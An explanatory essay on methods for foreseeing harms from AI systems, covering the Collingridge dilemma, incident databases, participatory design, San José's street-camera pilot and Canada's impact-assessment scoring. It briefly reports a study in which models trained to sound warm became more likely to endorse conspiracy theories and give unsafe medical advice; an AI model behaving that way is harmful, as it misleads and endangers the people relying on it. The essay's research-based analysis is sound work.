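# How to foresee harms from AI systems when asking stakeholders is not enough

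## Why harms from AI systems are hard to foresee

Foreseeing harm from an AI system means working out what damage it could do, to whom and how often, before many people depend on it. Developers, public bodies and outside researchers all attempt this. One common method is participatory design, in which a developer designs a system together with the people who will use it or live with its effects. Other methods rely less on what those people know. A team can list the people a system may affect, deliberately attack the system, estimate failure rates from tests, or monitor it in use. All of these methods face the same difficulties. Some come from how companies build AI products, and one predates AI.

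### The basic terms

A pharmacy chain might put a chatbot on its website to answer questions about medicines. If a parent asks about a child's dose and the chatbot gives the adult dose, the child could fall ill. The illness would be a *harm*, which is damage to a person, group or institution that an AI system causes or helps to cause. A *hazard* is a state of the system and its surroundings that can lead to harm. Here, the hazard exists before the parent asks, and it includes both the chatbot's tendency to mix up doses and the lack of a pharmacist to read its answers. A *risk* is a possible harm together with its likelihood and severity, so a very rare fatal overdose and a common stomach ache can both be risks worth attention.

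A *stakeholder* is anyone who uses the system or feels its effects, whether or not they chose to. A child who never used the system is still a stakeholder if it affects them. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) separates interacting stakeholders, who use a system directly and on purpose, from non-interacting ones, who do not.

The definition of *incident* is less settled. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) compares two leading definitions. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, counts both alleged harms and near harms. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that runs its own monitor, counts only events that led to harm and classifies those that plausibly could have as "hazards". Totals from the two sources therefore do not measure quite the same thing. The broader definition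 is more useful for foresight because a near miss reveals much the same risk as an accident.

### From model to product

The pharmacy almost certainly did not build the model behind its chatbot. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, describes how such systems are usually built. A developer collects a very large number of examples of text, images or sound and spends weeks or months training a model on them. This produces a base model with broad knowledge that is not specialized for any task. The developer then refines it with narrower examples and with feedback on its answers. Finally, the developer integrates the model into a system by joining it to other parts, such as a chat window, web access and filters that block harmful content. The report gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT,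 which is a system that combines several models with an interface and other software.

*Release* is the point at which a developer lets people outside the company use the model. They may reach it through the developer's own product or through a connection that lets other firms build on it. Some developers also publish the model's weights, the numbers set during training, for anyone to download. After release, one company can build a customer service chatbot on another company's model, and its customers may never learn whose model it is. The developer has tested the model but never met these customers, and the company that knows them may know very little about the model.

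Older AI tools left less room for that second gap. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing: Lessons from Policing* (2026) contrasts general-purpose models with tools built for one task, such as predicting where crime will occur. An organisation that built such a tool had to define the task and how to measure success, and researchers could gather evidence about that task over years. An organisation can get a general-purpose model running without any of this, so safety questions become optional additions to a system already in use. A careful organisation can still ask them, but it will find much less evidence about its particular use than the builders of narrow tools had.

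### The Collingridge dilemma

In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma in controlling new technology. To avoid a harmful effect, people must know that a technology has or will have it while they can still change the technology. He argued that this seldom happens. Early on, the technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its harmful consequences to justify changing it. He wrote that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

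Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 engineers and governments could easily have changed how people built and used cars, but they could not have foreseen air pollution or the problems with lead in petrol. Decades later everyone could see the damage, but change had become hard because technologies come to depend on one another, so changing one means changing many. Such harms are hard to foresee early on because, according to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a technology's effects become evident only once people have put it to use, scaled it up and made it part of social and economic life.

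AI looks easier than cars to change after release in one respect, because a company that runs a model on its own computers can alter it for every user at once. No carmaker could do that to cars already on the road. But a company cannot recall weights that people have downloaded, and Bengio and colleagues point out that products in healthcare, finance and education now depend on a few models, so repairing one after release disrupts those products. The other half of the dilemma, foreseeing harms early, is probably harder for AI, because a general-purpose model has no fixed list of uses to think through. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar "evidence dilemma" for governments, in which acting early may entrench useless or harmful rules and waiting for proof may leave people exposed.

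Collingridge largely gave up on prediction and advised favoring decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and undo it at little cost. Croy raises the good objection that being able to correct mistakes costs money, and that a developer cannot decide how much to spend on it without some idea of which mistakes are coming. For example, nobody in 1908 could have budgeted for monitoring air pollution.

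Croy responds that foresight is a matter of degree. The electric car of 1990 was new, yet people could forecast its effects far better than anyone in 1908 could forecast those of the car. Similarly, Genus and Stirling argue that knowledge about a class of similar decisions may be enough to avoid the big mistakes, even without knowledge of the particular technology. This approach seems right for AI, because a new model usually resembles its predecessors in many ways, and there is already a long record of what went wrong with those.

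### Four questions

"What harm will this system do?" is really several questions, and a method that answers one of them may be useless for another.

Any list of what could go wrong with an AI system may be incomplete. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compares three such lists: risks that developers described in model cards, the documentation published alongside models on Hugging Face; risks that researchers had named; and harms recorded in the AI Incident Database. Malicious use, such as fraud with faked videos, made up over 22% of the recorded harms, 17% of the researchers' risks and only 4% of the developers'. Of 64,116 model cards with a section on risk, about 85% had nothing of substance in it, mostly because the developer had left the template unfilled. The incident database also has gaps, because it relies on news reports, which favour sudden events.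 Social, economic and environmental harms made up 18% of the researchers' risks but 4% of the incidents. Rao and colleagues take this as a sign that such harms are slow and hard to trace, not that the researchers worried needlessly.

It can be hard to foresee whom an AI system will harm. Li and colleagues studied 499 reported incidents with generative AI, the kind that produces text, images, sound or video, and found that most harmed people who were not using the system. The most frequent cause was malicious use, with 198 cases, compared with 56 in which a system presented false information as fact. In an earlier analysis of 639 incidents with AI of all kinds, most harm fell on the person using the system. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI itself. If they are right, a developer who studies only its users will miss most of the people it could hurt. Even a single group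 can be involved in many incidents. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) covers 1,331 reported incidents in which someone under 18 plausibly came to harm or credibly could have.

None of these collections can show how often failures happen. Calculating a rate requires a count of failures and a count of the occasions on which a failure could have happened, and nobody knows how many uses those 499 incidents came from. Risk, as defined above, requires a rate or at least a rough likelihood, so the collections can list harms but can't establish their risk.

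Outsiders who want to know what harms AI systems are already causing mostly can't learn it from the companies involved. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) examined 9,001 incidents recorded since 2016 and found that the companies themselves had reported fewer than 2% of them. It also compared the incidents with the reports that companies listed in the United States must file for investors. For 1,901 incidents, there were filings from both before and after the event. In half of these cases, the company disclosed no risk of that type either before the incident or in its next regular filing. This doesn't show that the companies failed to foresee the harms, since a company can foresee a harm and judge that investors need not hear of it.

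The methods divide roughly by which of these questions they answer. Impact assessments, which are structured written inquiries into whom a system may affect, address the first two. So do scenarios, which are plausible stories of use not meant as predictions. Hazard analysis traces how the parts of a system and the people around it could combine to cause harm, so it mainly answers the first. Red teaming, the deliberate attempt to make a system fail, can prove that a failure is possible but gives little information about how common it is. Statistical estimates from tests address how common a failure is, as do replays of past conversations using a model not yet released. Only monitoring after release answers the last question directly.

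### Three ways to miss a harm

Some harms are hard to foresee because nobody has thought of them. Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020), in *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment*, take the phrase "failure of imagination" from the writer Arthur C. Clarke, who used it in 1962 for forecasts that failed to capture how complicated the future would be. Li and colleagues took their categories from earlier lists of AI harms, but the incident reports included one harm that was on none of the lists they had reviewed: machine-made material flooding a place meant for human work. Several magazines had closed their online submission pages because their editors could not keep up. The same thing later happened to the curl project, which maintains a widely used program for transferring data and paid outsiders to report security flaws. According to the technology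 news site LWN, its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, added a form asking people to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. The project ended the payments in January 2026. No single report had to contain anything dangerous for this to happen, so checking the model's answers one at a time would not have revealed the problem.

Sometimes people anticipate a harm but run too few tests to detect it. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 replies, a test of 1,000 replies has about a 90% chance of finding none. At a million replies a day, the same chatbot would give about 100 dangerous answers daily. Bengio and colleagues cite a medical study in which models that scored well on standard tests still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers when researchers examined more than 300,000 real interactions. The number of interactions may not fully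 explain that result, since patients also ask different questions from those on a test.

And sometimes the system or its use changed afterwards. In another study that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers further trained language models to sound warm and empathetic. This made them 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their scores on standard tests stayed about the same, so a company that made this change would not have found the increase in errors by repeating its old tests.

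It is useful to treat imagination, scale and change as separate problems because their remedies differ. Running a million tests does not help if nobody has told the tester what counts as a failure. Imaginative people cannot tell whether a failure happens once in a thousand replies or once in a million. Neither approach can show that a model will still be safe after the company changes it next month.

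### Predicting one future, preparing for several

In *Anticipation Is More Than Prediction*, Katzman, Dillahunt and Green (2025) argue that computer scientists usually treat foreseeing harms as predicting what a system will do, and then either narrow the task to technical errors or give it up as impossible. They propose *anticipation* instead, which combines foresight with action. A team considers a wide range of possible consequences and builds the capacity to prevent or lessen them. The process has four steps. The team plans the exercise (whom to involve, what to count as the system, which outcomes to look for), identifies possible consequences, acts on the results, and evaluates how the exercise went.

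They imagine the US Department of Veterans Affairs offering a chatbot to veterans who are waiting to see a counsellor. A team trying to predict the outcome might estimate how many veterans will stop seeking human help, while a team trying to anticipate harms would list several possibilities. Veterans may come to depend on the chatbot. The department may cite heavy use of it as a reason to cut in-person services, a harm that no test of the chatbot's answers could reveal. The law may change so that some of what veterans have typed becomes dangerous to them. The team can prepare for each possibility without knowing which will come true, for example by committing the department not to use the chatbot to save money, or by protecting the data however the law changes. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) describes the OECD's approach to foresight similarly, as a move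 from planning for one expected course to making plans that stay sound across several.

If a team foresees a harm and prevents it, the forecast was wrong in the narrow sense that the harm never came, but the exercise served its purpose. Katzman and colleagues would therefore judge a team by its process: how it looked for harms, what it wrote down and whether it acted. They would have regulators do the same when deciding whether a harm was "reasonably foreseeable", a phrase that existing policies use without setting a standard.

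When nothing bad happens, a team that prevented a disaster has the same record as one that worried needlessly, and a process that looks diligent can be mere paperwork. Katzman and colleagues grant that some companies will treat the process that way, but reply that the paperwork at least leaves a trail for auditors. The framework also comes from a review of earlier writing in future studies, safety engineering and the governance of new technologies, so it is supported by argument rather than a trial. Croy's objection to Collingridge applies here too. No team can prepare for everything on its list. A department that can pay for either more counsellors or a longer test of the chatbot has to judge which harm is more likely and which is worse, and that requires some prediction.

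## What participation can and cannot foresee

People who will live with an AI system know things about their own lives that its developers do not, so an obvious first step is to ask them what could go wrong. Participatory design goes further and involves them in the design work. They can foresee more harms if they can learn more about the system in advance, but whether anyone acts on their warnings depends mainly on who holds power.

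### Origins in the Scandinavian workplace

Participatory design grew out of projects that researchers and Scandinavian trade unions ran together in the late 1970s. Workers feared that computers would replace skilled jobs or take the skill out of them. According to *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025), they set up democratic procedures to influence how employers introduced computers, rather than trying to keep computers out. The method relies on mutual learning. Designers study how people work now, workers learn what the technology could do, and both explore alternatives together.

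The setting probably mattered as much as the method. Workers knew their jobs better than any designer did, so they could say a lot about how a new machine would affect them. The movement also held that workers had a democratic right to shape their tools, and strong unions made it hard for employers to ignore them.

Large American companies took up the method in the 1970s and 80s without most of this. *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) describes how makers of office technology brought in users to improve products and save time and money. Customers got some benefit, but participants did not have to gain anything and were very unlikely to gain power. Sherry Arnstein ranked forms of citizen participation in public decisions on a ladder from extractive to empowering. In a passage the paper quotes, she called participation that does not redistribute power "an empty and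 frustrating process for the powerless".

### How much say participants get

*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) draws on nine traditions of participation to build a similar scale for AI, which runs from designers consulting people to participants owning the project. For the pharmacy chatbot, consulting might mean showing parents two versions of a warning and asking which is clearer. Further along the scale, parents and pharmacists might decide which questions the chatbot may answer. If they owned the project, they could decide that the chain should not have a chatbot.

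Delgado and colleagues then examined 80 research papers that described their approach as participatory AI, and interviewed 12 of the researchers who wrote them. Most of the projects consulted people about implementation details rather than letting them make key design decisions. *Reconfiguring Participatory Design to Resist AI Realism* (Gautam, 2024) reports that 10 of the 80 projects in that review involved people in setting the scope and purpose, and only 3 involved them throughout. In most projects, then, participants could influence how a system would work only after someone else had decided its purpose. Parents in such a project could ask for a clearer warning, but they probably could not propose hiring another pharmacist instead.

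The researchers behind these projects chose to call them participatory, so ordinary commercial development presumably gives people even less say. Those whom Delgado and colleagues interviewed often wanted to hand over more power but lacked the time and money. Some projects instead used proxies, such as a person who spoke for a group or even a program that imitated its members. Proxies are a poor substitute when the aim is to foresee harm. A program that imitates parents can reproduce worries that parents have already expressed, but it has no experience of giving medicine to a sick child at night, so it may miss the unexpected worries that a developer most needs to hear.

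Most participatory work on AI also comes late, after developers have made the core technical decisions, according to Elmqvist and colleagues. They also cite research on a "participatory ceiling", a limit on how much control a community can have over the large models that other companies build on. The pharmacy chain could invite its customers to redesign every part of its chatbot and still have no influence over the model inside it.

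Inviting the right people is also hard. A workshop of users would leave out the non-users harmed in most of the incidents that Li and colleagues studied. For *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025) interviewed 12 people whose connection to AI systems is indirect, including activists and workers who supply data. The paper argues that meaningful participation requires people to be informed, then to consent, and then to have some power over the outcome. Even informing people is difficult, because a designer cannot brief everyone whose writing went into a model.

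### The argument that AI defeats participation

*Does AI make PD obsolete?* (Bratteteig and Verne, 2018) asks whether participatory design (PD) still works when the technology includes AI. According to Gautam's summary, the paper argues that participants have to know what AI can do, turn ideas into designs, and judge the effects. *Towards a New Participatory Approach for Designing Artificial Intelligence and Data-Driven Technologies* (Hossain and Ahmed, 2021) explains why Bratteteig and Verne think AI makes each of these harder.

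People who don't know what a technology can do will struggle to suggest good uses for it or to worry about the right failures. Designers can normally explain their software to them, because somebody wrote the rules it follows. But a system that learns from examples gets its behaviour from its training data and from statistical processes that are hard to inspect. Its designers cannot fully foresee what it will do, so they cannot fully explain it.

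Turning an idea into a design is also harder because much of an AI system's behaviour depends on the choice of data and statistical method, and designers find it difficult to settle these early on, when participants have the most influence.

In a conventional project, participants then judge the result by trying a prototype and saying whether it suits them. Bratteteig and Verne argue that a learning system's effects appear only over time, often after the project has ended, so a verdict on the prototype means little. Some systems also learn from their users, who may become so anxious about teaching the system the wrong thing that it loses some of its value.

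Bratteteig and Verne trace all the new difficulties to AI technologies that "change unpredictably over time". They conclude that the classic methods of participatory design can still help with parts of the process. For the rest, they recommend discussing possible futures to avoid unwanted ones, which resembles the anticipation that Katzman and colleagues later proposed. Hossain and Ahmed overstate the conclusion when they say that Bratteteig and Verne declare participatory design obsolete.

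Hossain and Ahmed object that Bratteteig and Verne treat all machine learning as if it used neural networks, the kind of model that is hardest to explain. Some methods are much simpler. For example, a "nearest neighbours" program classifies a new case by finding the past cases most like it, and a designer can show a participant exactly which cases those were. The correction is fair, but it helps little with chatbots, which run on neural networks. Hossain and Ahmed also propose alliances between participants and managers that outlast the design project, to deal with effects that appear late. These alliances might keep people involved long enough to see the effects, but Hossain and Ahmed had not tested the idea.

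*Designing AI for Online-to-Offline Safety Risks with Young Women* (2022) provides some practical evidence for the first two difficulties. The study involved young women in designing AI for services that introduce strangers who may then meet in person. Most participants knew little or nothing about AI, so the researchers prepared them with presentations and exercises. This took time that the women could have spent on their own designs, and the examples risked influencing their ideas. After four sessions, the group had still not reached the stage of building a model. The researchers needed a separate study for that, with mostly new participants, and had to translate the first group's ideas for a later activity in which that group took no direct part.

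### Fixed models, updated models and agents

The argument about unpredictable change depends on the kind of system people are judging. Some companies download a model and run their own copy, which stays the same until they alter it. If the pharmacy did this, its customers could try the chatbot for a week and the model would be the same a year later, so Bratteteig and Verne's main worry would mostly disappear.

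Even so, a trial would miss a lot. Elmqvist and colleagues note that an AI system can give different outputs for the same input, so a parent who gets a correct dose today could get a wrong one tomorrow. There would also be too few participants to catch rare errors, since even 20 people asking 50 questions each would see only 1,000 answers. Participants would be much better at foreseeing changes around the chatbot. For example, pharmacists with no knowledge of AI could warn that the chain will be tempted to cut the staff who check the chatbot's answers.

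Many companies replace or retrain their models regularly, so participants' judgments of a model's answers may no longer hold after the next update. But these companies choose when to update, so they could bring participants back before each change. That would cost money, and few people have time to return every few months. The participants would not have to start over, though, because much of what they said before would still apply. For example, a wrong dose is just as dangerous to a child after an update as before it. The idea that every user is also a trainer applies fully only to systems that learn continuously while people use them.

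Agents are AI systems that take actions, such as sending messages or placing orders. Suppose the pharmacy's software could reorder medicines and contact patients. Even if nobody changed the model, its behaviour would vary with the records, websites and other programs it came across. No prototype session could show more than a few of the possible sequences of actions, so Bratteteig and Verne's doubts about judging effects seem stronger for agents than they were in 2018. Participants can still say which outcomes nobody should allow. A pharmacist might insist that a certain drug never goes out without a recent blood test, and that rule is useful even if the pharmacist cannot foresee how an agent might break it.

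### What the public knows and what it values

Surveys give some support to the claim that most people know little about AI. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) cites two of them. In a 2023 report by the Pew Research Center, only a small percentage of Americans could correctly identify AI in everyday situations, and a 2022 survey by the polling company Ipsos found that people often lacked a detailed understanding of what AI can and cannot do. Both date from around the time ChatGPT appeared. People have had far more contact with AI since then, but this may not have taught them much about how it fails, because a person can use a chatbot every day without noticing its mistakes.

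The research that Brauner and colleagues review gives mixed evidence on whether better information would reduce the public's fears of AI. In two studies, people who were more familiar with AI or more competent with technology trusted AI more. In another, people who knew more about ChatGPT saw AI as riskier. Expertise may also help only a little with forecasting, since earlier research found experts only slightly more accurate than lay people at predicting future developments.

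Brauner and colleagues surveyed 119 academic AI experts and 1,100 members of the German public about 71 things that AI might do or cause within ten years. Each person rated a random 15 for likelihood, personal risk, usefulness and overall value (how good or bad the development would be). On a scale from −100 to +100, the experts' average rating for risk was 19 and the public's was 35. For usefulness, the experts averaged 15 and the public −5.

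A gap like this can come from different beliefs about what will happen or different views of what is good. The ratings for single topics help tell these apart. Each cell below gives the experts' average, then the public's.

| Within ten years, AI… | Likelihood | Personal risk | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|
| destroys many jobs | 57 / 46 | 46 / 49 | 3 / −34 |
| drives cars independently | 60 / 69 | −11 / 36 | 50 / 4 |
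| destroys humanity | −76 / −20 | 31 / 42 | −81 / −43 |
| supervises our private life | 61 / 56 | 65 / 67 | −67 / −51 |

The public and experts both expected AI to destroy many jobs and saw similar risk in it. They disagreed about whether this would be bad, and teaching people how AI works would not settle that. Their disagreement about self-driving cars is at least partly factual. Both groups expected the cars, but the public thought they would be much more dangerous, and accident records could show who is right. On the destruction of humanity, the groups disagreed mainly about how likely it is. One group must be further from the truth, but the survey cannot show which, because it compares the public's answers with those of experts and not with what happened.

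There are reasons to read these numbers cautiously. Each person rated only 15 topics, so about 25 experts rated each topic. Most of the experts worked in Germany, and 11 of the 119 claimed only basic knowledge of AI. People took about ten minutes to give some 75 ratings, and Brauner and colleagues accept that they measured gut reactions more than considered judgement. The public's score of −43 for the value of AI destroying humanity is hard to take literally, because it is milder than the −46 for AI escaping human control.

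The experts also gave risk less weight relative to usefulness than the public did. When Brauner and colleagues estimated how much each rating contributed to people's overall judgement, usefulness counted about three times as much as risk for the experts and about twice as much for the public. Brauner and colleagues suggest that familiarity with AI may lead experts to give risk less weight. But people who expect to bear the harm and get little of the benefit have good reason to give risk more weight, even if they understand the technology perfectly.

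*Particip-AI* (Mun, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether 295 people in the United States could think of harms for themselves, rather than rate a list of statements. The study described a fictional technology much like today's generative AI, and a more powerful version five to ten years away. Participants listed tasks it might do and picked the one they thought it would change most. They then described the benefits of using AI for that task, the harm if it failed, the harm if somebody misused it, and who would suffer most. Next they described the good and bad results if nobody ever developed this use. Finally, they decided whether developers should go ahead.

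The participants named harms that complemented the experts' lists, including a loss of trust in institutions, and raised a need for rules to protect mental health. The median participant took only 25 minutes. These results show that lay people add variety, but the accuracy of their forecasts can't be checked because the technology was fictional. Participants' decisions were also more closely tied to what they expected to happen without a use than to what they expected to happen with it. A developer who collects only a list of harms would therefore miss much of what people base their judgement on. Lay people can also write full scenarios, join public red-teaming events or report problems once a system is in use.

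### What affected people know that experts miss

The best reply to Bratteteig and Verne is that many harms depend mostly on what an employer, a landlord or a city does with a model's output, and only slightly on how the model works. The people affected often know more about that use than any engineer. Birhane and colleagues argue that projects fail when they leave out such knowledge and rely on technical experts or elites alone. Ajmani and colleagues cite research on software that predicts risks to children for welfare agencies, where including parents in the design gave a fuller picture of how the software could fall short.

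Experts can make up for some of this by studying the setting, but they have to know there is something to study. For example, a magazine editor who already struggled to read every submission was better placed than a model tester to foresee the flood of machine-written stories.

This knowledge also lasts longer than knowledge of a model. A tenant who knows that the landlord looks for excuses to evict people can foresee how the landlord will use a new monitoring system, and will still be right after the software changes. But the tenant can't predict how often the system will mistake a visitor for an illegal subtenant, and may not think of that error at all.

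### San José's street cameras

A pilot project in San José, California, shows both the strength of this local knowledge and how little it can achieve alone. In July 2023 the city council told staff to test whether object-recognition software could automate enforcement of a 72-hour parking limit. *San Jose Is Training AI to Identify Homeless Camps* (Hammon, 2024) reports that, from that December, city employees drove a vehicle with a camera through one district and several companies trained their systems on the footage. The systems were meant to find potholes and illegally parked cars, as well as tents and vehicles with people living in them.

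The city's digital privacy office was already working with Data & Society, a research institute, on an assessment that let community organisations respond to the pilot and influence its scope. *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Young and Kneese, 2025) reports that many residents feared the city would use the system to penalise people living in vehicles instead of helping them find housing. They asked whether its purpose was enforcement, public safety or connecting people with services. They also questioned whether the city was doing enough about the high rents that pushed people into vehicles.

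The residents had good grounds for suspicion. Around the time of the pilot, the magazine Governing reported that the council had agreed to develop bans on recreational vehicles near schools and to create new tow-away zones. The city estimated that people were living in more than 800 of these vehicles. Anyone who followed local politics could see what a map of the vehicles might be used for, and an explanation of how the software recognised them would not have made that clearer.

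The City of San José's *Data Usage Protocols & Public Comment* barred staff from using the data to identify individuals or actively monitor for law enforcement. But police could request stored footage, and the permitted uses included finding parking violations and abandoned vehicles. People who live in their vehicles can lose their homes through parking enforcement alone, so these rules did not remove the hazard that residents had described.

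Then the *Guardian* published a front-page article about the pilot, which drew a fierce public reaction. Young and Kneese write that the article raised many of the same concerns as the residents had, but was more successful in getting the city to respond. The city shifted its goals from encampments and lived-in vehicles to road safety, which residents had named as a priority during the assessment. Their views therefore helped shape the new plan, although the city dropped the old one only after the article appeared.

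Other records suggest that the city's retreat was less complete. The US Department of Transportation's *Road Safety Conditions Pilot in California Using Computer Vision and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) confirms that the city removed encampment detection, but attributes this to limited capacity and privacy concerns. It also reports test results for lived-in vehicles. In September 2025, the City of San José's *San José AI Road Safety Pilot Data Shows 97% Accuracy* (2025) still listed lived-in vehicles among the things the pilot's AI was trained to spot. Young and Kneese, who took part in the assessment, are probably right that the press prompted the change, but these records leave its extent and cause uncertain.

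The tests also showed how accurate the software was, which residents could not have known. It detected potholes with 97% accuracy, rubbish with 88%, and lived-in vehicles with only 12.5%. Some people were concerned that it might mistake encampments for rubbish, which could send a cleanup crew to somebody's shelter even though the city had stopped looking for tents. Residents foresaw what the city might do with correct detections, and the tests showed how often detections might be wrong, so a city that relied on only residents or only tests would have missed a serious harm.

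### Foresight, the right to decide and the power to insist

Delgado and colleagues distinguish two reasons for inviting people to take part: it produces better results, and people should have a say in what affects them. Evidence that participants foresee harm badly would weaken only the first reason. People in San José would still have a claim to be heard about cameras on their streets even if every engineer could forecast the effects better.

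People with the right to decide on a system can still be wrong about its effects. A community can approve a system and then suffer from a fault that nobody involved in the decision could have detected. It can also reject a system that works perfectly, because accuracy may make the harm worse. If the software had recognised every lived-in vehicle, the residents' objection would have been stronger, because the city could have found all of them. More accurate predictions would not have resolved the dispute, which was about what the city should do to people with nowhere else to live.

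San José's residents could foresee the harm and had a process for saying so, but they could not make the city act. Young and Kneese say that such assessments, unlike regulation or a lawsuit, rarely compel an organisation to respond. Consulting people earlier can help a little. Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Toolkit* (2026), produced with a coalition of government bodies, advises officials to seek the community's views before they adopt a system, when Collingridge would have expected change to be easy.

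Young and Kneese also recommend that assessors report directly to senior officials, hold sessions in public and work with journalists. They acknowledge that working with journalists can put at risk the cooperation assessors often need from an organisation to examine a system. The Scandinavian unions were in a stronger position because their influence did not depend on an employer's willingness to give them access.

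## Impact assessment

San José was not obliged to act on the impact assessment its residents took part in, but Canada and the European Union have written such assessments into their rules. Canadian federal departments must already complete one before they use software to make or support decisions about people, and a similar duty will apply to some organisations in the EU from December 2027. A good questionnaire makes officials think about effects that nobody at a workshop would mention. It works less well when the officials do not know the answers or when the questions do not measure the harm.

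### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect in 2019. It requires departments to complete an online questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, for systems that assist or replace the judgement of federal officials. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes the version in force on 28 May 2026. Officials answer 65 questions about a system's risks and 41 about the steps they have taken to manage them. Answers are scored in points, and questions that the Secretariat considers more important for risk carry more weight.

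| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| *All risk questions* | 65 | 169 |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| Other mitigation | 37 | 67 |
| *All mitigation questions* | 41 | 77 |

The impact questions cover people's rights, health and economic interests, the environment, and whether anyone can reverse a decision. The data questions include whether the system uses personal information and how secret that information is. "Other mitigation" includes checks on data quality, audit trails, appeals and privacy protection.

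Officials add up the risk points and divide by 169. A score of up to 25% puts the system at Level I (little to no impact), up to 50% at Level II (moderate), up to 75% at Level III (high) and anything more at Level IV (very high). The duties increase with the level. At Levels III and IV, for example, a person must make the final decision, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains.

A score of 53% combines judgements about how serious the system's effects would be with facts about the project and its data. It is easy to misread as a 53% chance that the system will harm someone, but it includes no estimate of how often anything will go wrong. The World Privacy Forum (2024), a research group, warns that scores from tools like this one can create further risks when people misinterpret them.

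The form's weighting also means that severe effects on people cannot put a system at Level III without points from other parts of the form. The data questions are worth slightly more than the impact questions, so a system with the worst possible answer to every impact question and no other points would score 31%, which is Level II. No real system would score this way, since software that can seriously hurt people usually handles personal data too.

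### A worked score

Suppose a department wants software to decide who gets a grant for winter heating. Its officials complete the questionnaire and score 90 points on the risk questions. That is 53% of 169, which puts the system at Level III, where an official must make the final decision on every application.

The department deducts 15% from the risk score of 90 only if its mitigation answers earn at least 80% of the 77 available points, or 61.6 points. If they earn 62, the score falls to 76.5 (90 × 0.85), which is 45% of 169. The system is then at Level II, and the rule that a person must make the final decision no longer applies.

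The same thing happens to any system with a raw score between 51% and about 59%, and systems scoring between 76% and about 88% fall from Level IV to Level III. The deduction is all or nothing, so the heating department would get no reduction with 61 mitigation points, and the 62nd point would lower its risk score by 13.5 points.

Some reduction is reasonable, because a system with good safeguards is probably less dangerous than one without them. But the safeguards may have little to do with the danger. A careful privacy review earns points but does nothing for a pensioner whose application the software wrongly rejects. The department could earn its deduction largely from work on privacy, data and record-keeping, and then drop the requirement for a human decision that might have caught the mistake.

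### Consultation and unknown answers

The four questions on consultation are worth 10 of the 77 mitigation points. They cover whom the department consulted, at what stage, whether anyone raised concerns and what will happen to the feedback. A department that consulted nobody could still earn 67 points from the other questions, five more than it needs for the deduction. A department with a full score for consultation may have spoken to few people outside government, because the Secretariat's guidance includes federal colleagues among the people a department might consult, along with clients and the groups that represent them.

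The directive has other requirements, and departments must always consult their own lawyers before development begins. But the score gives departments little reason to ask heating-grant applicants how a mistake by the software would affect them.

Officials who do not know the answer to a question must select the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a safeguard that nobody can confirm should get no points, but on risk questions it makes a system look safer the less a department knows about it. If the heating department could not answer risk questions worth five points, its raw score would drop from 90 to 85, which is 50%, or Level II, before any deduction. Risk questions carry a maximum of 2.6 points on average, so two or three unanswered questions could be enough to lower the score this much.

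Departments complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase, when Collingridge would have expected them to know least. They complete it again before the system goes into production, and publish the second version. Repeating it should fill the gaps that officials can resolve by finishing the design, but not gaps about a model bought from a supplier who will not explain it. Giving unknown risks the highest score would make some harmless systems look dangerous, but it would also give departments and their suppliers a reason to find out what the risks are.

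### A visa system at Level II

Canada's immigration department uses software to sort temporary visa applications from people abroad. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares the department's published assessment with what applicants wrote on Reddit.

The software sorts applications by complexity and automatically finds some applicants eligible, but it cannot refuse anyone. Officers make the final decision on each application, and they do not see the rules that the software used to sort it. The department rated the system at Level II and judged that it would have "little to no impact" on rights and freedoms, partly because the software could only make positive decisions.

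Canada's National Research Council carried out an outside review of the model, which applicants could not have done themselves. The model is a decision tree, a program that reaches its answer through a series of simple tests that a person can follow. The reviewers praised its transparency and endorsed retraining it every three months. They also suggested trying more complex kinds of model, but the department kept the decision tree because it was easier to explain.

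The applicants had different concerns. Das and colleagues collected 3,227 posts from five forums about Canadian immigration, about 5% of which dealt specifically with these visas. People tried to guess how much money they had to show in the bank. One described a friend who was refused a visa for a four-hour stopover, supposedly because of insufficient finances. Another saw the official processing time rise from about 210 days to over 390. A pregnant woman wanted her parents with her for the birth and did not know whether to reapply at once or wait, because another refusal might hurt their later chances.

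None of this proves that the software harmed anyone. Reddit users are not a representative sample of applicants, and visa offices had long queues and terse refusal letters before they used algorithms. Sorting may have shortened the wait for simple cases, but it could also have lengthened the wait for complicated ones. The assessment contains little about how sorting affects an application afterwards. Applicants had identified a plausible harm, but the public record lacked the information needed to check it.

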